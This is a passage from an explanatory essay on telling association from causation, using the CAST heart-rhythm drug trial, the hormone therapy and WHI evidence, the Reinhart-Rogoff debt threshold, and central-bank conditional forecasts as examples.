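A policymaker could stay closer to the original conditions by asking about a smaller decision, such as whether to sponsor a particular bill this month. Only one person makes that decision, the date is near, and the policymaker can describe the political situation. The forecaster would still have to judge how much sponsorship changes the chance of a pause and what a pause would do, without any record of past pauses on AI training to learn from.

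## Hormone therapy and heart-rhythm drugs: what trials found

Researchers can test a medical treatment in a randomised trial, which they can't do with a national pause. In the two cases below, they ran trials only after doctors had spent years prescribing the treatments because of an association. The heart-rhythm drugs more than doubled the death rate. For hormone therapy, the trial did not find the large heart benefit that earlier records had suggested, and a later reanalysis of those records came much closer to the trial's result by changing the comparison.

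### Drugs for irregular heartbeats

Many people who survive a heart attack later have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These beats are a risk factor for death after a heart attack, and doctors often treated them with drugs (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991, *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*). Patients with fewer extra beats lived longer, and the drugs reduced the beats, but nobody had shown that the drugs helped patients live longer.

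The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. The patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Doctors first tried the drugs openly on each patient and kept only the patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. These patients were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. An ordinary clinic would therefore have counted the treatment as a success for everyone in the drug group.

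The organisers stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Arrhythmia deaths, which doctors had hoped the drugs would prevent, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo.

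Doctors could hardly have noticed this in their own clinics. Echt and colleagues found that non-fatal problems, such as heart failure, were equally common in both groups. A doctor with 20 of these patients would expect fewer than two deaths in ten months with the drugs and fewer than one without them. Doctors also expect some patients to die after a heart attack.

The third drug, moricizine, had a separate trial. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the organisers changed the entry rules to find patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias, who presumably had more to gain. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it. The organisers stopped this trial early too.

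CAST changed practice for decades. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* describes how doctors moved from flecainide's whole class of drugs to another class with its own toxic effects. Flecainide now has a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label, for patients with a previous heart attack and a weakened heart. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts that warning but argues that doctors wrongly applied CAST's result to conditions the trial never covered, such as cardiomyopathy.

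### Markers and levers

Damage from a heart attack can both trigger extra beats and make the heart more likely to fail. The damage is then a confounder, and the beats are a marker of it. If this fully explained the link between extra beats and death, suppressing the beats would not have changed the death rate. But patients on the drugs died more often, so the drugs must also have done harm in some other way, which Echt and colleagues could not identify.

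The trial therefore leaves open whether the beats themselves are dangerous. Perhaps suppressing them saved a few patients while the drugs' other effects killed more. Drug developers need to know, because a safer way of suppressing the beats might still be worth having. A patient deciding whether to take flecainide doesn't, because that decision depends on the drug's overall effect.

Extra beats served here as a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. Surrogates are attractive because they give quick results: a monitor can show within days that a drug suppresses extra beats, while a trial that counts deaths needs many patients and months or years. But a surrogate can predict death accurately and still be useless for judging a treatment. It is useful for that only if the treatment affects survival almost entirely through the surrogate. This depends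 on the treatment as well as the surrogate, so evidence from one drug may not apply to another. An indicator in a model of AI risk has the same limitation, since lowering the indicator may not lower the risk.

*Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) reports that only 3.9% of placebo patients died within a year, a low figure compared with earlier studies of heart attack survivors. The screening phase may explain this, because hearts whose extra beats are easy to suppress may be healthier to begin with. If so, a clinic that compared patients whose beats responded to a drug with those whose beats did not would have seen better survival in the first group, and would probably have wrongly credited the drug.

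### Hormones and heart disease

Hormone therapy after menopause replaces some of the oestrogen that the ovaries no longer make. It often includes a progestin, a synthetic version of the hormone progesterone. The therapy relieves hot flushes and prevents bone loss, and by the 1980s doctors also hoped that it would protect the heart. The review *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* reports that US prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992.

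Much of the evidence came from the Nurses' Health Study, which sent questionnaires to 121,700 American nurses in 1976 and every two years afterwards. *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention* (Grodstein, Manson and colleagues, 2000) reported on 70,533 of these women, who were followed after menopause for up to 20 years. The risk of major heart disease among women currently taking hormones was 0.61 times the risk among women who had never taken them (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.71). For oestrogen combined with progestin, the risk ratio was 0.64 (0.49 to 0.85).

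Grodstein and colleagues adjusted for confounding. Adjusting for age alone gave an estimate of 0.54. Adding other risk factors raised it to 0.61, largely because hormone users were leaner and smoked less, and adding diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise raised it only to 0.64. Readers could reasonably have concluded that any remaining confounding was small.

The Women's Health Initiative (WHI) then tested the combined pill in a randomised trial, giving hormones to 8,506 women aged 50 to 79 and a placebo to 8,102. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reported that heart disease was more common with hormones, with a hazard ratio (the ratio of the two groups' event rates over time) of 1.29 and a confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.63. The organisers had stopped the trial after an average of 5.2 years because breast cancers had crossed a preset limit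 and the overall harms exceeded the benefits. Strokes and blood clots in the lungs were also more common with hormones, while hip fractures and colorectal cancers were less common. Total mortality hardly differed between the groups.

The final estimate of heart risk was slightly lower. *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003) reported a hazard ratio of 1.24 (1.00 to 1.54), or 39 cases per 10,000 women a year with hormones and 33 without. Correcting for repeated analyses of the data during the trial widened the interval to 0.97 to 1.60. The trial is therefore much better evidence against a 36% reduction in risk than for an increase.

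Cholesterol was another surrogate that failed to predict heart attacks in the trial. After a year, LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, had fallen by 12.7 percentage points more in the hormone group than in the placebo group, and HDL cholesterol had risen. Anyone judging the pill by cholesterol would have expected fewer heart attacks. Manson and colleagues point out that oestrogen also has unfavourable effects, such as raising levels of substances involved in clotting.

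Hormone use then fell sharply. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put boxed warnings on the products in 2003 (Dopico, 2026, *The HRT Boomerang*). By 2020, according to the FDA, only about 2 million women aged 46 to 65 received a prescription, though the country had some 41 million women aged 45 to 64.

### Treating the nurses' records as a trial

A common explanation for the conflict, that women who chose hormones were healthier in ways the questionnaires missed, may be only part of the answer. The nurses who took the combined pill had 1.45 times the stroke risk of those who never took hormones, close to the trial's 1.41. To explain the whole conflict, hidden good health would have to protect the heart while doing little to prevent strokes, which share many of the same causes.

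In the trial, the extra risk was greatest in the first year, with a hazard ratio of 1.81 (1.09 to 3.01). The Nurses' Health Study compared current users with women who had never used hormones, and less than 8% of the current users' follow-up time fell in their first year of use. This comparison was flawed because, as *Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* explains, most current users had already come through the dangerous period when researchers began to follow them.

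The questionnaires made this worse, because Grodstein and colleagues classified each woman for two years at a time by her answer at the start of the period. A nurse who began hormones just after filling in a form and had a heart attack a year later would count as a case among the non-users. This may help explain why the published relative risk for women in their first recorded year of use was only 0.40, although that figure rests on nine cases. Grodstein and colleagues warned that they could conclude little about the first months of use.

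So the study estimated the risk for a woman found to be taking hormones. A doctor can start a patient on hormones, but can't make her someone who has already taken them for five years and got through the first year unharmed.

In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reanalyzed the nurses' data to answer the doctor's question. Three of the paper's eight authors had also written the 2000 report. The team treated the study as a sequence of small trials. For each trial, they divided the women who would have been eligible at that point into those who started combined therapy and those who did not, then followed both groups. As in the WHI analysis, a woman stayed in her original group even if she later stopped or started treatment.

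| Heart disease, hormones compared with none | Nurses, reanalysed | WHI trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First two years | 1.42 (0.92–2.20) | about 1.5 |
| Whole follow-up | 0.96 (0.78–1.18) | 1.24 (1.00–1.54) |
| Menopause less than 10 years earlier | 0.84 (0.61–1.14) | 0.89 |
| Menopause longer ago | 1.12 (0.84–1.48) | 1.22 (10–19 years), 1.71 (20 years or more) |

The trial's figure for the first two years, calculated by adding up its cases (80 with hormones and 51 with placebo), is very close to the reanalysis. The agreement is looser over the whole follow-up. The new estimate is about three-fifths of the way from the old 0.64 to the trial's 1.24 on a logarithmic scale, the natural scale for ratios. Hernán and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difference to differences between the two studies in length of follow-up and in the women's time since menopause.

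They also estimated the effect of staying on the treatment. Women who keep taking a pill differ from those who stop, so excluding those who stop would reintroduce confounding. They instead weighted each woman by the inverse of the probability that someone with her history would do as she did. Dividing by that probability is the same step that separates intervening from conditioning in a Bayesian network. The estimates were 1.61 (0.97 to 2.66) for the first two years and 0.98 (0.66 to 1.49) overall.

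If the reanalysis had been done before the trial's results came out, it would have undermined the claim that the combined pill cuts heart disease by a third, because its interval for the whole follow-up excludes 0.64. It would not have established the early harm, because both intervals for the first two years are compatible with no effect. Hernán and colleagues also knew the trial's results when they designed their analysis, so the match is less impressive than a successful prediction would be.

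Some support comes from women the WHI followed outside the trial. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* compared 53,054 of them with the trial's participants, keeping women who were already taking hormones but grouping them by how long they had done so. *Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* reports that, with this grouping, the heart results were consistent with the trial's. Analysts therefore don't have to discard existing users, as long as they keep track of time since starting.

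Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, turned the approach into a general method. The analyst first describes the "target trial", the randomised trial that would answer the question, and then imitates it as closely as the records allow. Specifying who would be eligible, what treatment they would start and when follow-up would begin exposes flawed comparisons like the original one, which *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* cites as a poor match for any target trial.

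The method can fix a badly posed question, but it can't adjust for a confounder that nobody recorded. The analyst still has to assume that, among women with the same recorded history, those who start hormones are no healthier than those who don't. *Are Target Trial Emulations the Gold Standard for Observational Studies* (Pearce 2023) discusses epidemiologists' disagreement about how far to take the approach. Within those limits, the nurses' data could answer a causal question reasonably well once the question matched a decision.

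### Age at starting and the new labels

On 10 November 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that the FDA would remove boxed warnings about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from menopausal hormone products. The warning about endometrial cancer stays on products that deliver oestrogen alone to the whole body. For whole-body treatments, labels will recommend starting within ten years of menopause or before age 60. HHS argued that women in the WHI trial were 63 on average, more than a decade past the usual age of menopause, and took a formulation that is no longer common.

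The FDA approved the first six new labels in February 2026 and three more, for oestrogen patches, on 30 October, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026). Warnings about heart disease and breast cancer remain elsewhere in the patches' prescribing information. EconoTimes also reports that the FDA did not convene an advisory committee for either the 2025 announcement or the latest changes. OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025) reports that some doctors support the decision but others object to how the agency reached it.

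Scientists disagree about whether hormones protect the heart when women start taking them early. Hodis argued in *Assessing benefits and risks of hormone therapy in 2008* that the trials had found harm because they enrolled women long after menopause. The estimates in the table give this some support. But the trial's estimate of 0.89 for women with recent menopause is based on 65 cases of heart disease, too few to rule out either a worthwhile benefit or some harm, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The results are less encouraging when the same women are grouped by age. Among those in their fifties, there were 37 cases with hormones and 27 with placebo, or 0.22% against 0.17% a year. The new labels treat being under 60 and being within ten years of menopause as alternatives, yet in this trial the estimated risk with hormones was higher for women who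 met the first criterion and lower for those who met the second.

Even a clear difference between these groups would not settle when a particular woman should start hormones, because the trial randomised women to hormones or placebo, not to a starting age. It can estimate what hormones do for women who are recently past menopause, which is what a doctor needs for a patient of 52. Advising her on whether to wait ten years would require an estimate of the effect of delaying treatment, which is a different intervention.

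Lower hazard ratios in the later years of the trials do not by themselves show that hormones become protective after causing early harm. In the WHI trial, the hazard ratio fell to 0.70 from the sixth year on. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* describes a similar pattern in an earlier trial of women who already had heart disease, with hazard ratios of 1.52 in the first year and 0.67 in the fourth and fifth. If hormones bring on heart attacks early among the most vulnerable women, the treated women who remain are a hardier group than the remaining women on placebo. Comparing only the women who remain conditions on something that the treatment affects, which undoes the randomisation.

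HHS went well beyond the trial evidence when it said that women who start early may reduce their cardiovascular risk "by as much as 50%". That figure is the top of the 40 to 50% range that Manson and colleagues give for the old observational studies. Vajenda's *Vintage Data, Modern Misinformation* criticises the FDA for basing its claims about the heart, bones and brain on three old publications when better studies exist. FactCheck.org's *Makary, RFK Jr. Exaggerate Chronic Disease Benefits of Menopausal Hormone Therapy* notes that the therapy is not currently recommended for long-term protection of the heart or brain. The closest support in the reanalysis is an estimate of 0.54 for women who start within ten years of menopause and stay on treatment, but its interval runs from 0.19 to 1.51.

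Removing the warning is easier to defend than the 50% claim. A 52-year-old woman with severe hot flushes has a good reason to take hormones even if they don't benefit her heart, and the trial's raw difference for women in their fifties is about five extra cases per 10,000 a year. A healthy woman who takes them only to prevent heart disease relies on an effect no large trial has confirmed.

Better evidence will be hard to get. The Medical Letter, which reviews drugs for doctors, expects the new labels to increase use among younger women and would welcome long-term safety data on the products they commonly take. But heart disease is rare at that age, so a conventional trial would have to follow some 80,000 women for five years to detect a one-fifth reduction from the placebo rate for women in their fifties. That is nearly five times as many women as the WHI enrolled. Much of the evidence will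 probably have to come from the records of women who start hormones under the new labels, and researchers will need to follow each woman from the day she starts.

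## The 90 per cent debt threshold and austerity

Economists can't assign public debt to countries at random, so they have to use historical records to study whether it slows growth. *Growth in a Time of Debt* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2010) analysed about 200 years of such records from 44 countries, at a time when the financial crisis was pushing up debt in most rich countries. Its best-known result covers 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009. Reinhart and Rogoff sorted each country's years into four groups by the ratio of government debt to GDP, the value of annual output, and compared growth across the groups. Average growth was about 3 to 4% a year in the three groups with debt below 90% of GDP and −0.1% in the group above it. Median growth was about one percentage point lower in the group above 90% than in the other groups.

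These conditional figures describe growth in years when debt was high, whatever the cause. But a finance minister needs to know how growth would change if the government raised or lowered its debt. Reinhart and Rogoff wrote that they would not try to determine how the debts had built up, yet the same paper refers to "the nonlinear effect of debt on growth". It also suggests a mechanism, in which interest rates jump as a country nears its debt limit and force painful tax rises and spending cuts. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which issued the working paper, went a little further in its summary for general readers, *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010). The summary says that nations typically see growth slow when debt reaches 90%, which sounds like a description of what happens to a country after its debt passes that level.

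### How officials used the figure

In a February 2010 lecture, George Osborne, who became Britain's finance minister that May, warned that debt above about 90% of GDP risks "a large negative impact on long term growth", as quoted in a reader's comment on the economics blog Mainly Macro (2016). Central Banking's *High debt heralds new rate policy* reports that Osborne cited Reinhart and Rogoff and said Britain had already passed 90% if one counted various off-balance-sheet liabilities. But Reinhart and Rogoff counted only central governments' gross debt, so their threshold did not apply to his larger total.

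Olli Rehn, the European commissioner for economic and monetary affairs, used the 90% figure in a 2011 speech, which appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Debt, Governance, and Growth*. Crediting Reinhart and Rogoff's book *This Time Is Different*, he said that countries with debt above 90% of GDP "tend to grow more slowly". In the next sentence, he moved from this association to a causal claim, saying that high debt can crowd out economic activity and "thus simply hamper growth". Rehn found the conclusion particularly relevant because Europe's debt averaged around 85% of GDP, and he wanted every member state to put its debt ratio on a downward path.

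*Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) reports that a 2013 budget plan from Paul Ryan, the Republican chairman of the US House Budget Committee, cited only this research as evidence on how high debt affects growth. The plan said the research had found "conclusive empirical evidence" that gross debt above 90% "has a significant negative effect on economic growth".

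### The averaging and spreadsheet errors

Herndon and colleagues obtained the working spreadsheet from Reinhart and Rogoff in April 2013 and recalculated the averages:

| Debt as a share of GDP | Published average growth | Corrected average growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 30% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| 30–60% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 60–90% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Above 90% | −0.1% | 2.2% |

A formula that stopped five rows early left out five countries, including Belgium, which spent 25 years above 90%. The calculation also omitted the first post-war years of Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when all three had high debt and mostly grew well. Reinhart and Rogoff also averaged each country's growth within a debt group, then weighted every country equally, regardless of how many years it had spent in the group. Any one of these three choices or mistakes alone would have lowered the top group's average growth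 only from 2.2% to 1.9%. Together they lowered it to zero, and a copying error lowered it further to −0.1%.

Together they distorted the average so much largely because of New Zealand. With 1946–49 left out, its only year with debt above 90% of GDP was 1951, when output fell by 7.6%. That year counted as much as Britain's 19 years, in which growth averaged 2.4%. Restoring the four missing years would by itself have raised the published average to about 1.4%.

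Reinhart and Rogoff accepted that the spreadsheet formula was wrong but defended their weighting. Their defence is partly right, because 19 consecutive years in one country are not 19 independent pieces of evidence, as Herndon and colleagues acknowledge. But it is much harder to justify giving a single bad year in another country the same weight as all 19.

The corrections remove the sudden drop at 90%, but growth above that level is still a percentage point lower than in the group just below it. A reader could therefore accept every correction and still conclude that governments should cut debt to raise growth.

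### Slow growth as a cause of debt

That conclusion would be a separate error, which correct arithmetic can't prevent. Herndon and colleagues didn't address it, and assumed for their recalculation that debt affects growth. But slow growth also raises debt, because in a recession tax revenue falls and spending on unemployment benefits rises. The debt-to-GDP ratio exaggerates this reverse causation because a recession also shrinks GDP.

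Suppose a country has debt of 80 and GDP of 100. A recession then cuts GDP to 95 and raises debt to 86, so the debt ratio rises from 80% to 90.5%. That year is counted in the group above 90%, with growth of −5%, even though high debt did not cause the recession.

Suppose five countries start the year in this position and only one has a recession. The other four grow by 3% without borrowing, and their ratios fall to 77.7%. Growth averages −5% above the threshold and 3% below it, a gap of 8 points, even though debt has no effect on growth in this example. If somebody had given all five an extra 20 of debt at the start of the year, they would all have ended it above 90%, and their average growth would still have been 1.4%, the same as without the extra debt.

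Common causes can produce the same pattern. In the post-war data, which end in 2009, US debt was above 90% of GDP only in 1946–49, after the country had borrowed heavily to fight the Second World War. Output fell by 10.9% in 1946 as the war economy wound down, so the war and its end explain both the debt and the slump. Banking crises are another confounder. Reinhart and Rogoff had themselves found that public debt rises by more than 80% on average in the three years after a crisis, and a crisis can slow growth in many ways that don't involve government debt.

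Even mistakes in the statistics can create a link between debt and growth. *Public Debt and Growth* (Ash, Basu and Dube, 2017) points out that overestimating this year's GDP makes growth look too high and the debt ratio too low.

### Growth before and after high debt

If high debt slows growth, the slowdown should come after the debt. *How does debt influence growth?*, Arindrajit Dube's post for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, tests this. A debt ratio 10 points higher was associated with growth 0.18 percentage points lower in the same year. The shortfall was larger in earlier years, at 0.25 points or more in the longer windows. It was about 0.12 points in the following year and 0.05 points over the following ten years, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. Debt remained higher during that decade, with 10 extra points in one year associated with at least 7 extra points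 over the next ten.

Calhoun (2015), in *A Graphical Analysis of Causality in the Reinhart-Rogoff Dataset*, found that low growth predicts rising debt even among countries with the same level of debt. Critics had questioned the direction of causation long before the spreadsheet errors came to light. Bivens, in *(Final?) Notes on the Reinhart/Rogoff saga*, recalls testing it on US data with John Irons in July 2010, within months of the Reinhart-Rogoff paper's publication, and argues that the evidence better supports slow growth leading to high debt.

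The order of events is only weak evidence of causation, though. A barometer falls before a storm without causing it. Slumps often last for years, so a country that borrowed because of one may still be growing slowly afterwards, which would make its debt look harmful. Debt can also look less harmful than it is, if governments borrow more when they expect faster growth. The economists Miles Kimball and Yichuan Wang consider this possibility in Supply Side Liberal's *Instrumental Tools for Debt and Growth*. They had found no sign that high debt predicts lower growth five to ten years later, but such borrowing could hide real harm.

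### Looking for an accidental change in debt

Economists often try to get around such problems with an instrumental variable. This is something that changes the action, shares no causes with the outcome, and affects the outcome only by changing the action. A lottery that offered some labs a free safety audit would be a good instrument for audits. If the relationship is linear, the analyst can then calculate:

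Effect of debt on growth = change in growth associated with the instrument ÷ change in debt associated with the instrument

Ugo Panizza and Andrea Presbitero applied this idea to public debt in 2014. As Ash and colleagues describe it, their instrument was the change in the value of a government's foreign-currency debt when exchange rates move. For example, if a government owes dollars worth 20% of its GDP and the dollar rises by 10%, its debt rises by 2% of GDP without any new borrowing. Panizza and Presbitero concluded that the association between debt and growth is probably not causal.

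Exchange rates also affect growth in other ways, which can distort the estimate. Suppose each extra point of debt cuts growth by 0.01 points. The 2-point rise would then lower growth by 0.02 points. If the weaker currency also helped exporters and raised growth by 0.02 points, the two effects would cancel and the formula would estimate debt's effect as zero. An analyst can adjust for the exchange rate and compare countries with different amounts of foreign-currency debt, but those countries may differ in other ways that affect how they respond to a weaker currency. The method also estimates the effect of an accidental revaluation of debt. Borrowing to build a railway or cutting pensions to repay debt could affect growth quite differently.

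Ash and colleagues tried a simpler instrument, a country's debt five years earlier. A recession this year can't have caused that debt, but decades of slow growth could have, and could also explain slow growth in the years ahead. This instrument therefore corrects for short recessions better than for long stagnation.

### Reinhart and Rogoff's reply and the later evidence

After the 2013 critique, Reinhart and Rogoff replied that they were "very careful in all our papers to speak of 'association' and not 'causality'", the New Statesman reported. Their *Debt and Growth Revisited* (August 2010) did describe their results as facts about a "contemporaneous link". But the original paper's phrase "effect of debt on growth" is causal language. Project Syndicate also quotes a Bloomberg View column in which they called 90% an "important marker", and an argument by Reinhart that more countries would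 pass it if doing so were not risky. Countries may stay below 90% for other reasons, such as never having fought a long war or rescued their banks.

Their better defence is *Debt Overhangs* (Reinhart, Reinhart and Rogoff, 2012), which looks only at periods when debt stayed above 90% for at least five years. Growth in these periods was more than a percentage point lower than at other times. A single recession can't easily explain that, but long stagnation can. Japan's growth, for example, had slowed years before its debt passed 90% in 1999.

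The most thorough later test among these studies is the one by Ash and colleagues, who used data on 22 developed countries from 1956 to 2003. They estimated how much annual growth differs when debt is higher by 100% of GDP:

| Comparison | Difference in annual growth |
| --- | --- |
| Growth in the same year | a little over −2 points |
| Growth over the next five years | −1.4 points |
| The same, adjusted for calendar year and recent growth | −0.6 points |
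| The same, also using earlier debt as an instrument | −0.6 points |
| Next five years, comparing each country with itself over time | about −1.5 points |
| Next five years, with the adjustments, data since 1970 only | about 0 |

Neither of the −0.6 estimates is statistically significant in the paper's main results, and the study found no sign of a threshold at 90%. The −1.5 estimate is stronger evidence against the view that debt is harmless. It compares each country with itself, which removes lasting differences between countries, but it doesn't adjust for recent growth, so some reverse causation may remain. The −1.5 result also disappears in the data since 1970, which are more relevant to current policy. But the sample leaves out the high debts that followed the 2008 crisis.

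Other researchers have found that high debt harms growth. Checherita-Westphal and Rother (2012), in *The impact of high and growing government debt on economic growth*, studied 12 euro-area countries and put the turning point at about 90 to 100% of GDP, with damage possibly starting at 70 to 80%. Ash and colleagues object that the study fitted a symmetrical curve, so if debt hurts growth above the turning point, it must help growth below it. In a review, the Finnish research institute ETLA says more cautiously that persistently high and rising debt may harm long-run growth. On balance, the evidence since 2010 gives little support to a sharp drop in growth at 90% in advanced economies, but it does not rule out a modest harmful effect, which could still add up to a lot over several decades.

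There may be good reasons to limit debt anyway. *Europe's Fiscal Tightrope* (Celasun 2026), a speech by an International Monetary Fund (IMF) official, also uses 90% of GDP as an average benchmark for European countries. The IMF estimated the debt level beyond which each country would struggle to stabilise its debt, then subtracted a small buffer. This benchmark concerns the risk that lenders lose confidence, so it varies between countries and doesn't depend on the growth averages.

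Ministers also can't set the debt ratio directly. They choose taxes and spending, and cuts may reduce output. In an invented example, a government with debt of 90 and GDP of 100 cuts spending by 1. If output falls by 1.5 and tax revenue by 0.6, debt falls only to 89.6 while GDP falls to 98.5, and the ratio rises to 91%. The size of this effect was disputed at the time. Olivier Blanchard, then the IMF's chief economist, had found that cuts were doing more harm than official forecasts assumed. NIESR (2013), a British economic research institute, quotes a letter in which Rehn told finance ministers that the debate "has not been helpful". But the debate was more relevant to their decision than the average growth of countries with high debt.

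### Cause or justification

Whether the paper caused austerity depends on what governments would have done if nobody had published it. Citations can't settle this, because a minister who already wants cuts will look for research that supports them.

In Britain, the timing suggests that the paper served to justify austerity rather than cause it. Osborne (2008) condemned "reckless government borrowing" in October 2008, more than a year before the paper appeared. He also had other arguments in 2010. In *Our first task must be to cut the deficit in Britain's finances*, he made protecting the country's credit rating his first benchmark. The TaxPayers' Alliance's *George Osborne's Mais Lecture* shows that his February lecture also relied on a warning from the Bank for International Settlements that high public debt would reduce long-term growth.

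The introduction to the House Budget Committee's *Concurrent Resolution on the Budget* (2012) argues mainly from the danger of a sudden debt crisis. The House passed Ryan's next budget too, but according to Financial Advisor, Senate leaders rejected it, so his use of the paper is better evidence of its influence on debate than on spending. Rehn argued that Greece had to cut because private lenders had shut it out, which would have been true whatever effect debt at 90% of GDP had on growth.

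The paper probably still had some effect. Herndon and colleagues quote the economist Paul Krugman's view that it may have had more immediate influence on public debate than any earlier economics paper. A precise threshold from two prominent economists is easier to campaign on than a general worry about borrowing. It may have won over people who would otherwise have opposed cuts or wanted slower ones, though nobody has measured how many.

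The 2013 correction provides a rough check on whether the −0.1% figure was the main reason for the policy. If it was, the correction should have weakened the case for the policy considerably. But Mainly Macro (January 2015) was still criticising Osborne for claiming that high debt inhibits growth.

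## Central-bank forecasts that assume an interest-rate path

Interest rates pose the same problem as public debt. Central banks usually raise rates when the economy is strong, so high rates and strong growth tend to appear together in the data, even though raising rates slows the economy. *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (Balke and Pearl, 1995) points out that average outcomes in past data show the effect of a policy only if past decisions did not respond to the economy. Most of the variables that governments want to control, including interest rates, do not meet this condition.

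Central-bank economists can't avoid the problem, because the officials who set rates regularly ask how the economy would look at a different rate. Since the 1980s, economists have gradually come to distinguish conditioning on a rate path from imposing one.

### Forecasting with a vector autoregression

A common tool for both questions is the vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each of several variables from the recent values of all of them. *Conditional Forecasts in Dynamic Multivariate Models* (Waggoner and Zha, 1998) uses one with six monthly US series: commodity prices, the money supply, GDP, consumer prices, unemployment and the federal funds rate (the short-term rate the Federal Reserve steers). Each equation predicts one series from the previous 13 months of all six, so it has 79 coefficients including a constant. Analysts estimate the coefficients from past data,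 without needing a theory of what causes what.

The predictions are never exact, and economists treat the errors as mixtures of independent "shocks". A shock can be a sudden rise in consumer spending (a demand shock), a failed harvest (a supply shock), or a rate decision that departs from the central bank's usual response to the economy (a policy shock). A forecast therefore combines the path the economy would follow without further shocks with the effects of any shocks that occur.

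To make a forecast conditional on a rate path, the analyst fixes the future rate at, say, 5% for a year and works out which future shocks would produce it. Many combinations would. Waggoner and Zha show that the most likely one has the smallest sum of squares, with each shock measured in its own standard deviations. If r is the gap between the assumed path and the path without shocks, and the condition on the shocks ε is R′ε = r, then

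most likely shocks = R(R′R)⁻¹r

The forecast for every other variable follows from adding up the effects of these shocks.

Waggoner and Zha tested conditional forecasts on a difficult period. They took data up to December 1980, added the actual average federal funds rate for each year from 1981 to 1984, and forecast everything else. When they treated the estimated coefficients as exact, the forecasts were far off, and the 2.13% fall in GDP in 1982 lay near the tail of its forecast distribution. When they allowed for uncertainty about the coefficients, most of the actual figures fell in or close to the 68% probability ranges. Conditional forecasts can therefore be good at predicting other variables given a path for interest rates. But this exercise can't show what would have happened if the Federal Reserve had chosen lower rates.

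### An invented example with one interest rate

Let r be the interest rate and y be output, both measured as deviations from normal. Suppose that

r = d + m

y = d − 0.5r

Here d is a demand shock with variance 1, and m is a policy surprise with variance 0.25. The central bank raises the rate by one point for each point of extra demand, and each one-point increase in the rate lowers output by half a point.

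An analyst who learns that r = 1 knows only that the two shocks add up to 1. Some of the possibilities are:

| Demand shock d | Policy surprise m | Sum of squares | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | +0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.00 | −0.5 |

The second row has the smallest sum of squares of any possible mix, so the conditional forecast is +0.3. A high rate is mostly a sign of strong demand, which more than offsets the rate's own negative effect.

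Now suppose the central bank sets the rate to 1 regardless of demand. Its choice then provides no evidence about demand, so the best estimate of d is still zero and expected output is −0.5, which is its value under do(r = 1). This matches the bottom row because a policy surprise in this model affects output only through the rate.

An analyst can get the +0.3 without knowing either equation. In a long record of this economy, the rate has a variance of 1.25 and a covariance with output of 0.375, and dividing the second by the first gives 0.3. But other economies would produce exactly the same record:

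| How the economy works | Output expected on seeing r = 1 | Output expected if the bank sets r = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bank responds to demand, and higher rates lower output | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| The bank responds to output, and rates have no effect | +0.3 | 0 |
| The bank picks rates at random, and higher rates raise output | +0.3 | +0.3 |

Waggoner and Zha prove the general result that a forecast conditional on a rate path is the same however the analyst divides the errors into shocks. Economists who disagree about how monetary policy works can therefore still agree on the forecast, but they can't use it to determine who is right. Thomas Doan, Robert Litterman and Christopher Sims, who introduced these forecasts, warned that "no automatic causal interpretations arise from models like ours".

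### Saying which shocks produce the path

*Structural Scenario Analysis with SVARs* (Antolín-Díaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramírez, 2018) developed a method that requires the user to specify both a path for the interest rate and the shocks that produce it. All other shocks keep their usual distribution, so they remain uncertain and average zero. In the invented example, the forecast is −0.5 if the user names only the policy surprise, +0.5 if the user names only demand, and +0.3 if the user names both, which matches the ordinary conditional forecast.

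An earlier version of the work, Antolín-Díaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramírez (2017), in *Structural Scenario Analysis and Stress Testing with Vector Autoregressions*, applied the method to US growth, inflation and the funds rate from 1955 to 2015. With no conditions, the model forecast growth of around 2%, inflation recovering towards 2%, and a funds rate that approached 2.5% by the end of the forecast. They then assumed that the rate would rise by half a point every quarter until it reached 5.25%. The later version, which uses more variables and data up to 2019, considers a cut instead. The results were:

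| Assumed funds rate | Conditional forecast | Policy shocks alone produce the path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up half a point a quarter to 5.25% | Output booms and inflation rises rapidly | Output slows and inflation falls below 1% |
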